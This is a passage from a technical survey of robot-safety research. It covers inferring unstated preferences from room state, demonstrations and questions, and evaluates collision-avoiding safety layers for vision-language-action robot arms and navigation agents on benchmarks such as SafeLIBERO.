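A penalty on changes would also protect objects better than people. A broken vase is a lasting change, so the robot is penalized for it. A mug that passes two centimeters from someone's face leaves the room as it would have been, so the near miss incurs no penalty unless the robot's model includes the chance that the person will move. People expect a robot to keep its distance even when nothing happens, and this expectation shows in how they guide the arm rather than in the state of the room afterward.

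## Studies of recovering unstated constraints from behavior, surroundings and questions

An impact penalty applies to every change in the recorded state, whether or not anyone minds it. A robot could instead look for evidence of what people mind but haven't said. Researchers have looked for such evidence in the condition of a room, demonstrations, people's answers to questions, and what a designer never tested.

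### What an intact vase reveals

People have usually lived in a room for some time before a robot arrives, so the room already reflects what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built a method on this observation in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still unbroken, so she probably cares about the vase.

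The robot considers many reward functions that Alice might have. For each one, it simulates how she would have behaved before the robot arrived, assuming she usually but not always picks good actions. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now, and chooses the reward function with the highest total.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose two equally long routes lead to the door, and one goes through the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the vase survives *n* trips with probability 1/2ⁿ. If she cares, it always survives. A robot that starts out thinking both equally likely, and then sees an intact vase, should believe that she cares with probability

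1 ÷ (1 + 1/2ⁿ).

This is 67% after one trip, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. The carpet gives no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not Alice has walked on it.

In a newly arranged room, *n* is zero and the probability stays at 50%. An intact vase that the movers put down an hour ago is almost no evidence about the people who will live with it. The evidence is just as weak if Alice's usual route never passes the vase. Shah and colleagues tested this case with a vase far from Alice's path but directly on the robot's. Their robot broke the vase, while robots with either of two kinds of impact penalty went around it. In another version, their robot did not know where Alice had started, so it considered every possible starting point. Some of her possible routes then passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

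The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting, and it learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns correctly what to avoid, because the vase seems to have survived for longer. A robot that overestimates the age of a new arrangement will therefore tend to be too careful with it, which is better than not being careful enough.

The method's main advantage over impact penalties is that it can tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. In another of the small grid worlds, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and the robot's instruction mentions only a door. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery, so the train stopped. With the new method, the robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, so it kept the train supplied with batteries. But it also inferred that Alice dislikes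 batteries, because it could hardly distinguish this from a wish to keep the train running. The mistake did no harm there, but in another room it might lead a robot to waste batteries.

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, the designers had chosen the features (quantities computed from the state, such as the number of broken vases), and the worlds were small enough to list every state. Even with better engineering, the state of a room would show lasting changes but not habits, such as keeping hot coffee away from people's faces.

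### What demonstrations reveal

Demonstrations show such habits if the system looks at more than the instruction. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) try to fix the input filter that uses GPT-4 to select the objects relevant to an instruction. They acknowledge that for "Throw away the can," this filter leaves out a laptop or a drill lying on the floor, even if the user always avoids electronics.

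The system searches for two demonstrations that start from the same filtered image but follow clearly different routes. Something the filter removed probably explains the difference. The system prompts GPT-4 with a description of both original scenes to list the preferences that could explain the change and estimate how likely each one is. If one is clearly the most likely, the system adds it to the prompt that produces the filter. If several are about equally likely, it queries the user.

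The team tried this on Spot, the four-legged robot. In the demonstrations, the robot walked over a shirt on the floor but went around a drill. Afterward it also avoided a laptop and walked over a pair of pants, although the demonstrations had included neither. The demonstrations showed that something about the drill mattered, and the language model identified the kind of object to avoid. Most failures came from the scene-description software, which sometimes detected an object but could not name it properly.

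The simulated results are less clear. The researchers tested nine unstated preferences, such as sweeping food around a stove only when it is hot. Robots with the repaired filter tended to succeed more often than those with the original one, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. The training data were also unusually helpful. For each preference, ten demonstrations included the feature that mattered and ten did not, whereas in a real kitchen every demonstration would include the stove, and it might never be hot.

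*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a demonstration with the robot's own best attempt. The method starts with a reward function that counts only the distance to the goal. The robot finds the best route under this reward, and GPT-4o names a feature that would explain how the demonstration differs, such as distance from the laptop. GPT-4o then writes code to compute the feature, the program learns new weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's route is close enough to the demonstration. Masked IRL's clarifying step makes a similar comparison, but only to complete the instruction, while this method can add a concern that the instruction doesn't mention.

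The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a mug, with one unstated preference at a time. The scores below are from tests with new goal positions, where 1 is the best possible route and 0 the worst:

| What the user cared about | Contrastive method | GPT-4o lists features without seeing a demonstration | Reward learned from the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
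| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Keeping the mug upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The comparison with a demonstration clearly helped with the laptop, but it helped least with the person, the case where safety matters most. Another method, which relied on prompts alone, scored 0.67 for the person, and both methods scored 0.53 when the person stood somewhere new.

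The experiment also gave the method information that a real robot would lack. The program decided when to stop adding features by comparing the two routes on the features the simulated user cared about. Peng and colleagues say a person would ideally make this judgment. A robot that compared the routes only on the features it already had might stop before finding the missing one.

### Reading the variation between demonstrations

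*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a newer method that measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and needs no pair of contrasting scenes. Suppose that in five demonstrations the mug passes 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 centimeters from a person, but 15, 25, 35, 55 and 70 centimeters from a laptop. The variance is 2.5 for the person and 500 for the laptop. The user was evidently controlling the distance to the person. The laptop may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy with the person and the coffee to attend to it.

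Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who care about each feature and demonstrators who don't. The robot compares how much each feature varies in the user's demonstrations with how much it varies in the simulated ones, and infers which features the user most probably neglected. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When learning from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to what they show about the laptop and less to what they show about everything else.

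In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally recovered the user's reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features. Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behavior.

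These differences are small, and most of the gain came from the weighting. When the researchers applied the same weighting to the demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot always named the right feature, and participants had heard beforehand that the arm should avoid people and electronics. The study shows that naming a neglected concern can be useful, but it did not test whether the robot could find one in real people's demonstrations.

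After the robot named a feature, the participants' demonstrations varied more on the features it had not named, which suggests that people paid less attention to those features. A question about the laptop could therefore make people less careful around a bystander while they demonstrate. The weighting compensates for this only if the earlier demonstrations were careful.

Merker and colleagues also use a relevance filter. When the scene includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, GPT-5.2 first discards the features that don't matter, so that the robot won't ask the user needless questions about the fork. GPT-5.2 is prompted to judge whether ignoring a feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome. This criterion is much closer to harm than the one in Masked IRL's prompt, and the filter kept the person, the laptop, the table and the mug's tilt. However, the prompt describes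 the cup as fragile and likely to slip and mentions a human right next to the table, which makes the danger hard to miss. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer 0 when in doubt. The filter could discard a rare hazard because ignoring it doesn't commonly lead to harm, and then the robot would never ask about it.

All three methods have trouble when no demonstration came near the hazard. If the user always works at the other end of the table from the vase, no two routes differ because of the vase, and the robot's best route matches the demonstrations without any term for it. The distance to the vase may also vary little because the user repeats the same motion, and the robot could mistake this for care and not ask about the vase. Spot's behavior around the laptop suggests a partial solution, since a demonstration near one hazard can teach the robot to be careful around similar ones,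 though somebody still has to demonstrate near the first.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also ask directly what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of a scene into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it has no information about. The robot treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user gives permission to change them. If some plan changes no forbidden features, the robot can act safely without asking anything, and it asks only to find a better plan.

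People soon tire of questions, so the robot first drops those that could not affect its choice. For example, if no useful plan would move a certain box, the robot leaves the box alone and doesn't ask about it. From the remaining questions, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by asking that question instead of another.

Suppose a robot is fetching coffee, and nobody has said whether it may dirty the rug, leave the door open or push a box aside. It may ask about one of the three. It has four plans:

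| Plan | Time | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the door, pushing the box aside | 5 s | Door and box |
| Across the rug | 12 s | Rug |
| Through the door, around the box | 15 s | Door |
| The long way | 30 s | Nothing |

If the robot asks about the rug, the worst case is that the user minds the rug but not the door. The robot then takes 30 seconds when a question about the door would have let it take 15, so the regret is 15 seconds. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user minds the door but not the rug, and the regret is 30 − 12 = 18 seconds. A question about the box is useless by itself, because the only plan that moves the box also needs the door, so its regret is also 18 seconds. The robot should therefore ask about the rug, although the fastest plan doesn't involve the rug.

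Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on 1,500 random maps, each a six-by-six grid with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search, but in less time. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when many carpets could matter and the robot could ask about only a few. Every map had a path that avoided all the carpets, so the robot always had a plan it knew to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the harder case in which the robot has no such plan and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

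This approach treats anything the user leaves out as protected, whereas a relevance mask would ignore it. It requires a complete model of the scene and a list of everything the robot might change, with the harmless items, such as the robot's own position, already marked as allowed. It also misses harm that changes no listed feature, so the robot would not ask before carrying hot coffee past someone's face.

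### Avoiding what the designer may not have considered

When a robot has nobody to ask, it can still treat its reward function as uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and consider where the designer tested it. In their example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to cross dirt and grass. She writes a reward that favors dirt and tests it on maps with only these two surfaces and a target, without considering that the robot might encounter lava.

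They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the test environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behavior it produces in testing),

where *β* expresses how good the designer is at this. None of Alice's maps contained lava, so a true reward that heavily penalizes lava explains what she wrote exactly as well as one that ignores it. After the inference, the robot is fairly sure about dirt and grass and completely unsure about lava.

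The robot's next move depends on how it plans. Suppose that crossing an unfamiliar patch saves steps worth 3 points, and that the patch itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The patch is worth 0 on average, so a robot that plans for the average reward crosses to save the 3 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. Crossing is then worth 3 − 10 = −7, so the robot goes around.

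On test maps where 5% of the squares were lava, robots that planned this way entered the lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 sensor readings for each square and no lava detector. It still avoided the lava when the designer's reward used the raw readings. When a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, because the classifier labeled some of the lava as target.

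The disadvantage is that the robot is too cautious. The same calculation sends it around a new rug, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Whether this matters depends on the room. If one unfamiliar object in 50 is fragile or dangerous, and each detour takes five seconds, the robot spends about four minutes on detours for every accident it prevents, which most people would accept. But if the new rug fills the doorway, the robot can't go around it and may refuse to enter a safe room. The researchers expect that such robots will need to ask follow-up questions.

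Doubt about the written reward also fails to prevent side effects if the designer's tests went wrong without anyone noticing, because the inference assumes that the reward led to good behavior in testing. If the robot knocked over a vase during a test and the designer kept the reward because nobody noticed, the robot has evidence that breaking vases is acceptable.

### What each method asks of people, and what a mask would remove

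The methods need very different things from people, and a mask that runs first can remove the evidence for any of them:

| Source of evidence | What people have to do | What a mask could remove |
|---|---|---|
| The condition of the room | Live there for a while before the robot starts | The unbroken vase |
| Demonstrations | Guide the robot near the hazard, and for some methods also without it | The object that explains a detour |
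| Questions | Answer them, after someone has listed what the robot might change | Any question about a masked object |
| The designer's tests | Write a reward and record where they tried it | The signs that something is unfamiliar |

Learning from the room takes the least effort, but it works only for damage that lasts. Demonstrations take more work, but they are the only one of the four sources that shows how much distance people keep from each other. Questions give the clearest answers but interrupt the user, so it makes sense to save them for what the room and demonstrations don't reveal.

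An input filter does the most damage if these methods have only the filtered scene to work from. The classifier in the lava experiment had a similar effect, since it assigned an unfamiliar surface to a familiar category before the robot could treat it as uncertain. The repair by Peng, Bobu and colleagues works because their system keeps the original scenes and goes back to them when it can't explain the user's actions from the filtered ones.

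A reward filter leaves the evidence in the state, so a separate program could examine it before training. For example, if the distance to a person hardly varies across the demonstrations, the program could change the mask's zeros for the person to ones. The real-robot demonstrations from Masked IRL whose instructions don't concern the person would be a good test. If people kept a steadier distance from the person in these demonstrations than simulated users who don't care about that distance, the data contain a constraint that a correct mask would have made the robot ignore.

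## Trials of safety layers that watch what the task ignores

A robot needs evidence to infer what people mind, and in a new room it may have very little. A safety layer can work without this evidence if its designer reverses the relevance filter. The reversed filter still finds the object the task concerns, but instead of discarding everything else, it treats everything else as something the robot must not hit. Nobody has to list hazards, because anything that isn't the target, such as a vase, is protected.

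Missing an object is also less harmful than it is with a relevance filter. If the reversed design fails to recognize the mug as the target, the robot can't pick it up, which is annoying but rarely dangerous.

### How KNOWS works

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a safety layer of this kind, called KNOWS. It runs alongside a VLA, needs no retraining, and checks each of the 20 commands the VLA sends per second.

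When a task begins, KNOWS outlines every movable object in the camera images and uses depth measurements to locate the outlined points in space. It encloses each object in the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains its points, because the gap between two ellipsoids is quick to calculate. After that, it keeps the shapes fixed and updates only their positions.

KNOWS finds the target by reading the VLA's attention. The VLA divides the image into patches, and each of its many attention heads assigns every patch a weight that affects its influence on the next action. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads during four runs and found that a few put much of their weight on the object the robot was about to grasp or place something on. They used the best of these heads. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* likewise predicts the intended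 grasp target from a VLA's internal states.

KNOWS adds up the head's weights on each object over several recent images and divides the total by the object's area. Suppose a large box gets 40% of the weight but covers ten patches, while a mug gets 20% and covers two. The mug has 10% per patch and the box only 4%, so the mug is the target. If no object is clearly ahead, KNOWS treats everything in the scene as an obstacle.

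The last step uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. Here, *h* is roughly the gap between the gripper's ellipsoid and an obstacle's. KNOWS requires every command to satisfy

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*(now),

where *γ* is at most 1. If *γ* is 0.2 and the gap is 10 centimeters, the gripper may come at most 2 centimeters closer in the next step. If the gap is 1 centimeter, it may come only 2 millimeters closer. The gripper can therefore approach an obstacle ever more slowly but never reach it. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality for every obstacle, KNOWS picks the one closest to the VLA's own. A command that is already safe passes through unchanged, and if no safe command exists, the arm stops.

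KNOWS exempts the object the VLA is reaching for, even if the user asked for a different one. If the VLA mistakes a vase for the mug, its attention will probably be on the vase, and KNOWS will let the gripper touch it.

### Results with still and moving obstacles

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. It adds obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks in four suites. The Spatial suite varies the layout, Object varies what the robot has to move, Goal varies the result it has to achieve, and Long contains tasks with several stages. At level I, the obstacle stands near the target, and at level II it stands in the arm's path. These are the level I results:

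| Suite | Runs with a collision, without and with KNOWS | Runs that completed the task, without and with KNOWS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.5% → 32.5% | 67.5% → 63.0% |
| Object | 83.0% → 6.5% | 43.0% → 71.0% |
| Goal | 95.0% → 10.0% | 51.0% → 87.0% |
| Long | 86.0% → 45.5% | 58.5% → 49.0% |

In the Object and Goal suites, the safety layer also made the robot much better at its task. Hu and colleagues, who saw the same effect with their own layer, explain that an unprotected robot often knocks over an obstacle that then hides the target. They also found that a layer can hurt performance because its corrections may push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high ones, and the VLA may not recover. This is more likely to happen during long tasks, which may be why KNOWS did worst on them. At level II, it lowered task success in the Long suite from 47.0%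 to 35.0%, and 39.5% of runs still included a collision.

Park and colleagues also built a simpler layer that gets the obstacle's exact outline from the simulator at the start and never updates it. This was an advantage while obstacles stayed still. Averaged over the four suites and both levels, the simpler layer had collisions in 20.8% of runs, compared with 27.4% for KNOWS and 82.3% for the robot without a layer.

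At level III, which Park and colleagues added, the obstacle moves for a second and a half during the run:

| Suite | Collisions without a layer | With a layer that checks once | With KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

Outside the Spatial suite, checking once was little or no better than having no layer. KNOWS also raised the average share of runs that succeeded without a collision from 25.5% with the simpler layer to 55.8%. Park and colleagues deliberately made the obstacle slower than the arm, so the results don't show whether KNOWS could avoid a hand that darts across the table.

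The updates take about 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available at 20 commands per second. Reading the attention head takes less than 1 millisecond, and detecting the objects takes 19. The researchers measured these times on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors, so a household robot would probably need a detector that requires less computation.

### The rest of the arm and the rest of the room

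KNOWS protects objects only from the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still knock over a vase. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) extend the barrier to the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. They count a SafeLIBERO run as unsafe if any object the task doesn't involve moves more than a centimeter. With their layer, 97.4% of runs were safe, compared with 21.3% without it and 77.5% when it covered the arm but not the held object.

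With a barrier around the gripper only, extending protection from one designated obstacle to all the objects outside the task raised the share of safe runs from 72.9% to 82.8%, but lowered the share that were both safe and successful from 55.6% to 46.3%. The full system raised the safe and successful share to 59.4%, but in another 38% of runs the robot harmed nothing and failed at its task. The safety layer received the list of objects the robot needed to touch from the simulator, so these figures leave out any mistakes about the target.

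Both systems still depend on a predefined set of objects. Park and colleagues trained their detector to outline objects that a robot can handle, and Zhen and colleagues prompt theirs with ten descriptions, including "bottle," "cup" and "plate." A person's hand is in neither set, so neither layer would reliably protect it.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by mapping occupied space instead of recognizing objects. Laser scanners and stereo cameras mark which small cubes of space contain something solid, and a program computes a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. This function serves as *h* for the whole arm and the held object. The program needs to recognize only the objects the robot is supposed to touch, so that it can remove them from the map.

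On SafeLIBERO, this layer raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. In the Object suite, it lowered task success from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the VLA sometimes tried to pick up an object that the layer kept it from touching. The researchers also ran the layer on a real arm putting a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm kept clear of both and finished the task twice. This shows that the design can protect a person who isn't named in the instruction or the software, though one demonstration can't establish a collision rate. The researchers acknowledge that an obstacle can still move faster than the arm can retreat.

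### Layers that need someone to name the danger

Hu and colleagues built a safety layer that gives a vision-language model the instruction and an image before the robot moves. The model must name the single most critical obstacle, preferably from a predefined list. The layer then fits an ellipsoid to that object and applies a control barrier function. It raised the share of SafeLIBERO runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%.

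Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, as long as the model named the right object and the ellipsoid encloses it. The proof doesn't cover anything else on the table. If the arm has to pass both a laptop and a vase, the model may name only one. The model also selects objects that might obstruct the arm, which may not be the ones people most want to protect.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, let the user name the danger, for example with "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle." They train one neural network to estimate whether an action can lead to a violation of whatever rule the user gives. If the estimate for the robot's next action is too low, the layer substitutes a safer one. This is more flexible than a fixed rule about collisions, but the results from camera images are poor:

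| Task | Collisions with a named object, without and with the layer | Task success, without and with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |
| Wiping a table | 84% → 72% | 62% → 6% |

Poor vision explains only some of the collisions. With exact object positions from the simulator, the collision rate fell to 48% in the wiping task but stayed at 46% in the block task. In a separate test with objects absent from training, collisions with the named object rose from 26% to 52% in the block task and from 38% to 56% in the wiping task.

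Even a perfect version of the layer would not protect objects the user doesn't mention. Tabbara and colleagues want it to enforce only what the user asks for, so they count it as a success when the robot can still touch an unnamed object. That makes sense for customizing a robot, but a user who wanted it to avoid the vase would have to remember to say so.

They also tested whether vision-language models could recognize violations in images. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, identified 56.4% of the violations and 95.2% of the harmless scenes. Four models labeled at least 98% of the violations harmless. The test was difficult because a violation could be a small shift in an object's position, which may not be visible at a single moment. Still, an impact penalty whose weight is adjusted using reports of harm would often miss damage if those reports came from these models.

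### Collisions that navigation scores hide

SafeLIBERO counts collisions, but the usual tests of robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building do not. In those tests, a run succeeds if the robot stops within three meters of its goal. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, reran six published navigation programs and recorded every contact. The share of successful runs that included a collision ranged from 38.5% to 56.8% across the programs, and it was highest for the program with the highest success rate.

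The simulator's default setting helps hide this problem, because a robot that walks into a wall or a chair slides along it and continues. When Pham and colleagues made obstacles block the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the best program dropping from 67.5% to 31.4%. Few published evaluations state which setting they used.

They then added a simple guard that works without retraining the program or recognizing any object. Before each step forward, it checks whether a depth camera shows at least 5 centimeters of clearance. It also records where the robot got stuck and blocks the same step there. When it blocks a step, it turns the robot toward a clear direction and returns control to the program.

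With sliding off, the guard reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% in the five programs tested, and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points. With sliding on, success rates stayed about the same, but the share of runs that succeeded without any collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. These are large gains for such a simple program, although some of them come from ending long spells of pushing against one obstacle. For three of the five programs, the number of separate collisions rose, because the robot hit one obstacle, turned away and hit another.

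Pham and colleagues also tested the two checks separately on one program. Remembering where the robot got stuck accounted for most of the gain in success, but only the depth check increased the share of collision-free successes. The depth check matters more for safety around people, since a memory of collisions helps only after the first one. None of the simulated buildings contained moving people, and the researchers have not tried the guard on a physical robot.

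### Harm without contact

A robot can avoid hitting things without identifying them if it knows where they are. These layers therefore need little knowledge, but this also limits what they can prevent. In the poisoning scenes of LBJ-Bench, a layer that prevents contact would keep the arm away from the baby but let the robot leave the medicine within the baby's reach. It would also let the robot turn on a burner with a tissue box on top, because the robot touches only its target, the knob.

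These layers would probably still fail to prevent some harmful contact. For example, a robot could push a microwave door shut on a cat, because the barriers described above cover only the arm and any object in the gripper.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, add rules that depend on what objects are. For each object in the scene, a language model judges whether it would be unsafe to hold the carried object above, below or around it, or in any of nine other spatial relations to it. The model also judges whether the robot should be more cautious near the object and whether it must keep the carried object level. The safety layer turns these answers into control barrier functions. When the robot is carrying water, for instance, the forbidden region around a laptop extends upward beyond the arm's reach, but the robot may carry a dry sponge over the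 laptop.

A person steered a real arm by remote control in 40 runs for each version of the layer. The table shows the average share of time during which the robot broke a rule in some of the scenes:

| Carried object and surroundings | No layer | Collision rules only | Collision rules and rules about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
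| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

Collision rules were enough for the sponge but made almost no difference for the candle, which can burst a balloon without the robot touching it. The zeros in the last column show that the arm followed the rules the language model produced, but not that those rules covered every danger, because the arm could not break a rule that did not exist.

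Brunke and colleagues tested the rules themselves on a separate set of more than 50 known constraints. Asked to list all the constraints at once, GPT-4o found 78% of them, and only 29% of its answers were correct. Asked about each possible constraint separately, it found 99%, and 60% of its answers were correct. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar home. Still, the result suggests that a language model can supply many unstated constraints when asked about dangers one at a time.

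Being this thorough takes many questions. In a scene with 17 objects, 12 spatial relations make 204 questions for a single carried object, and the researchers asked each one several times. They could do this because nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it. Their system also chooses its labels from a fixed set of object categories, which would not distinguish a lit burner from a cold one. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) also criticizes fixed spatial relations for ignoring how the layout of a scene affects the spread of danger. For example, a solid shelf between a candle and a balloon makes the candle less dangerous.

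*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) emphasizes that danger often comes from the combination of two objects. A designer could therefore have the language model reconsider the scene whenever the robot picks up something new, and leave collisions to a faster program. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes such a division, with geometric corrections at every step and slower checks by language models about once a second. An arm moving at half a meter per second travels about 50 centimeters between the slower checks, so they cannot replace the geometric corrections.

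Another option is to train the policy to refuse. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real arm with five kinds of danger, including ones that involve a baby or fire. A VLA trained only on safe tasks completed 39.6% of the dangerous ones. After training that included refusals, it completed 0.4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same. The result was much better than their simulations suggested, but someone has to think of a danger before adding refusals for it.

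None of these trials combined a safety layer with a relevance filter. Even if the layer could see the unfiltered scene, a barrier that only prevents contact would allow some alarming behavior. If *γ* is 0.2 and the reward draws the mug toward someone's face, the gap can shrink from 10 centimeters to about 1 millimeter in 20 steps, or one second, without breaking the rule. The designer could require a wider gap around people, but the layer would then have to recognize which obstacles are people.
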